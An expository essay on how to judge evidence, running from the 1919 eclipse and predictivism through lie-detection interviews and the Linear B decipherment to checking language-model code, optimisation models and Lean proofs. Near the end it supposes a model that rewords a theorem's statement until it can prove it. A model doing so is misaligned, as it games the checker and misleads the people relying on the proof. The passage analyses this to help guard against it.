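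Deciding whether a test was severe isn't always easy. During the 1919 eclipse, two expeditions measured how far the sun bends starlight. One set of photographs disagreed with Einstein's prediction, and the astronomers discarded it because they concluded that the sun's heat had distorted a mirror. Mayo thinks the data justified that conclusion, whereas Robert Hudson argues that there were historical grounds to doubt it. Hitchcock and Sober object that Mayo defines severity differently for cases like the exam average and cases like the 20 factors. She replies that both definitions express the same idea.

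### Whether the history of a theory matters

The economist John Maynard Keynes thought the special value of prediction was "altogether imaginary". In his view, someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, and that reason provides the extra support. If the hypothesis was only a guess, proposing it before seeing the data adds no support.

Colin Howson showed with an example that data can support a hypothesis built to fit them. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets from an urn, putting each one back before drawing the next, and 300 are black. She concludes that between 27% and 33% of the tickets in the urn are black. The draws support this hypothesis well, even though she built it from them.

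Howson also explained the apparent advantage of prediction without appealing to when the result became known. Suppose two rival theories are equally probable at first. One implies a particular result. The other has an adjustable quantity with ten equally probable values, one of which implies the result while the other nine rule it out. Once the result is observed, the first theory has a probability of 0.5/0.55, or 0.91, and the second, with its quantity now fixed, has 0.09. The second theory ends up less probable because its probability was spread over ten possible results. The probabilities would be the same even if both theorists had known the result all along.

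Many philosophers now defend a moderate position called weak predictivism, which holds that a successful prediction matters as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method or the absence of overfitting. Both sides can then be right about different situations. Someone who can inspect a theory, count its adjustable quantities and compare it with its rivals may learn nothing more from its history. But an observer often sees only the output, and then its history can matter. The clerk's card numbers and the program's fit their check digits equally well, but only the clerk's fit is evidence that the numbers are correct. Those who hold that only the logical relation between theory and evidence counts can accept this if they include how the number was produced in their background knowledge.

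A scientist who falsely claims to have predicted results she already knew deceives people about how strong her evidence is. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, quote Michael Gardner's remark that this would be dishonesty "akin to fabricating experimental results".

Dellsén points out that data collected before a theory existed have an advantage, because nobody can have faked them to fit it. A scientist who has already published a prediction has a motive to make the data agree with it. Fisher had this kind of suspicion about Mendel's peas, since an assistant who knows the expected ratio can produce it. Holding a relation out therefore protects against fitting the theory to the data only if something else prevents people from altering the data to match the theory.

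### Questions that liars did not expect

Police officers and courts often treat a consistent story as a sign of honesty. The Swedish psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall questioned liars and truth-tellers repeatedly about the same events and found that the liars' successive statements could be as consistent as the truthful ones. They explained this with their "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis. A liar has to remember what he said last time, so he keeps his account consistent by preparing a story and repeating it. An honest witness reconstructs the event from memory at each interview, and his account becomes less consistent as he adds, drops and alters details.

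Aldert Vrij and colleagues therefore looked for questions that liars wouldn't have prepared for. In *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009), they interviewed pairs of people about a lunch together in a restaurant. Some pairs had eaten there, and the others had to pretend that they had. An interviewer questioned each person alone, starting with questions a liar would expect, such as what the two had done in the restaurant. The interviewer then asked about the order of events and where people and objects had been, and had each person draw the layout of the room.

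The researchers compared the two answers within each pair. Answers to the expected questions didn't separate liars from truth-tellers better than chance. On the unexpected questions, liars agreed with each other less than truth-tellers did, and the similarity of the drawings alone was enough to classify about 80% of the pairs correctly. Two people who have only agreed on a story have no shared memory of the room to draw from, so each must invent the position of the tables.

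If the 80% applied equally to both groups, matching drawings would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If a pair were initially as likely to be lying as honest, a match would raise the probability that they were honest from 0.5 to 0.8. This evidence is weaker than the clerk's check digit, because honest people also forget where the door was and some liars make similar guesses. Two liars could also describe a real restaurant they had visited together on another day, and their drawings would then match for the same reason as an honest pair's. The method also depends on surprise, because suspects who learn that interviewers ask for drawings can rehearse one.

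### The tripod tablet

Michael Ventris's decipherment of Linear B passed a test that was much harder to pass by luck. The script survives mainly on clay tablets from Knossos in Crete and Pylos on the Greek mainland. Most of its signs stand for syllables, and others are small pictures of the things being counted. Ventris, an English architect, first used variations in word endings to build a grid of signs that shared a consonant or a vowel, without knowing how any of them sounded. In 1952 he guessed that some words on the Knossos tablets were the names of Cretan towns. The guesses gave him sounds for a few signs, he used the grid to extend them to many others, and Greek words began to appear. He had expected the language to be related to Etruscan, and at first called the idea that it was Greek a "frivolous digression".

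Sceptics had reason to hesitate, because Ventris's spelling rules left out many consonants, so that *pa-te* could be the Greek for either "father" or "all". With that much freedom, someone might find Greek in tablets written in another language, much as enthusiasts found Bacon's messages in Shakespeare. More readings from the same tablets could not fully settle whether the language was Greek, because Ventris had used those tablets to work out the signs' sound values.

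Carl Blegen, the American archaeologist who excavated Pylos, had found more tablets in 1952. The following spring he tried the provisional sign values that Ventris had circulated privately on a tablet that Ventris had not seen. Beside a picture of a three-legged cauldron and the number two, the signs read *ti-ri-po-de*, which is Greek for two tripods. Where the number was one, they read *ti-ri-po*. Next came pictures of jars, where the word beside a jar with four handles began *qe-to-ro*, "four", the words beside jars with three handles began *ti-ri*, "three", and the word beside a jar with no handles was *a-no-we*, "without ears". Blegen wrote to Ventris to ask whether coincidence could be ruled out.

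A rough calculation shows that wrong sign values would very rarely have produced the right Greek word beside a picture. Suppose that a wrong set of values turns each sign into any of 60 syllables with equal probability. Four signs then have 60⁴, or about 13 million, possible readings. Even if loose spelling let a thousand of them pass for a Greek word for the pictured vessel, only one wrong set of values in 13,000 would produce one. The words for the jars also had to match their pictures. Ventris's values, if wrong, would not really have been random, because he had settled on ones that made Greek words on old tablets. But that would do little to make the right word appear beside the right picture on a new tablet.

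The pictures matter as much as the fact that the tablet was new. They told Blegen roughly what each word should mean without relying on Ventris's values. A new tablet without pictures would have tested only whether the text sounded Greek. The test covered only the signs that appear on the tablet. Scholars still don't know the values of some rare signs, and confirming the other values doesn't reveal them.

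### Running the program

When a language model writes a program, running the program tests it independently of the model's own assessment. A successful run shows that the program works on that computer and gives a certain output for a certain input, but not that it solves the intended problem. Tests with known answers can show that the output is correct, but only for the inputs they cover. If the same model writes both the program and the tests, both can contain the same misreading of the task.

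Researchers have examined this gap in optimisation modelling, which companies use for decisions such as how many goods to buy from each supplier. A language model reads a description of the problem, writes a mathematical model with a goal and a set of constraints, and turns that into code. A program called a solver then finds the best plan. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the description requires 5B ≥ 2A, but the mathematical model and the code both contain 5B ≤ 2A. The mathematical model and the code match, and a solver will apply the wrong constraint without reporting an error.

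Researchers usually score such systems by whether the final number, such as the lowest cost, matches a known answer. Wu and colleagues inspected all 359 outputs in which one language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got the right number. Four of them (1.1%) came from a faulty mathematical model or faulty code.

| Problem | Fault | Why the number was still right |
|---|---|---|
| Packing boxes | Left out the rule that at least 5 boxes must be large | The best plan uses 6 large boxes anyway |
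| Buying chairs | Read a minimum of 10 chairs from one supplier as 10 orders, or 100 chairs | The minimum applies only in certain cases, and the best plan avoids them |
| Routing data | Gave every link the same capacity in both directions | The best route doesn't use the links whose capacity was wrong |
| Managing stock | Swapped the signs for shortage and surplus | A plan exists that incurs no penalties at all |

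The study's other figures allow an estimate of the likelihood ratio. Of the 442 outputs with a wrong number, the researchers reviewed 339 and found 321 faulty and 9 faithful to the description. They couldn't classify the other 9 because the description was unclear. A faithful output was between about 60 and 107 times as likely as a faulty one to give the right number, depending on how one counts those 9 and the 103 that nobody reviewed. A right number is therefore strong evidence that an output is faithful, but using this test requires knowing the right number, which a company with a new problem doesn't. The 9 faithful outputs also show that a wrong number doesn't prove a fault, since the answer key or the scoring program can be wrong.

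The rate of hidden faults may be much higher for other systems. In *OptArgus*, which shares several authors with the first study, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts label 6,292 outputs from language models. For some models, up to 31.1% of the outputs with the right number contained a fault. At that rate, the odds that such an output is sound are about 2.2 to 1. The difference may come partly from the experts' standard, which distinguishes 83 types of fault. One type is allowing fractions of things that come only in whole units, which doesn't change the number when the best plan happens to use whole units.

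A manager who needs only one answer may not care that the program left out a rule, if the rule wouldn't have changed that answer. The omission matters when she runs the program next month with new figures, and changing the figures is also a way to find it. When the minimum number of large boxes is 5, the program proposes 6 with or without the rule, so the omission doesn't show. If the minimum rises to 7, a program without the rule will still propose 6, and anyone can see that this breaks the rule without knowing the best plan.

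### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker such as Lean covers every case at once. A person or a language model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. Unless the kernel has a bug, a wrong proof can't pass, however persuasive it is or however many times a model tries. The reader still has to check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and has no gaps, since Lean lets users mark steps to fill in later. Lean can list everything that a finished proof assumes.

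The kernel can't tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. The twin prime conjecture, which nobody had proved when Lean's users began stating such problems formally, holds that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. A correct version is

for every n there is a p such that p > n **and** both p and p + 2 are prime.

Now suppose that someone writes "if" in place of "and":

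for every n there is a p such that **if** p > n, then both p and p + 2 are prime.

This version is trivial to prove by choosing p = 0. Zero is never greater than n when n is a non-negative whole number, so the "if" part is false and the conditional is true. Lean would rightly accept this proof, although the proof has nothing to do with primes.

A held-out test can expose such a mistake by replacing "both p and p + 2 are prime" with a condition that no number satisfies, such as "p is greater than itself". The faulty statement is still provable after this change, which it shouldn't be if it means that infinitely many numbers satisfy the condition. Mathematicians can test a new definition in a similar way, by proving that it has the familiar properties and that the standard examples satisfy it.

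The risk is greater when one model writes both the statement and the proof. If it fails to prove the intended theorem, it may reword the statement until it can prove it. Suppose this happens for one in fifty false claims. A formal proof then multiplies the odds that the intended claim is true by at most 50, however reliable the kernel is. Having a mathematician write the statement first, and preventing the model from changing it, removes this particular risk.

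In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, The Next Web reported. A mathematician has to follow the whole argument in those manuscripts, because a mistake in any step could invalidate the result.

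When a manuscript has a formal proof, Lean can check the steps while the reader concentrates on the statement and the definitions behind it. How much work this saves depends on the subject. The release includes a result about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros, which a specialist could state formally with few definitions. It also includes a result about a case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry whose statement depends on a long chain of definitions. A mistake in any of those definitions could mean that the proof is valid but proves a different theorem.
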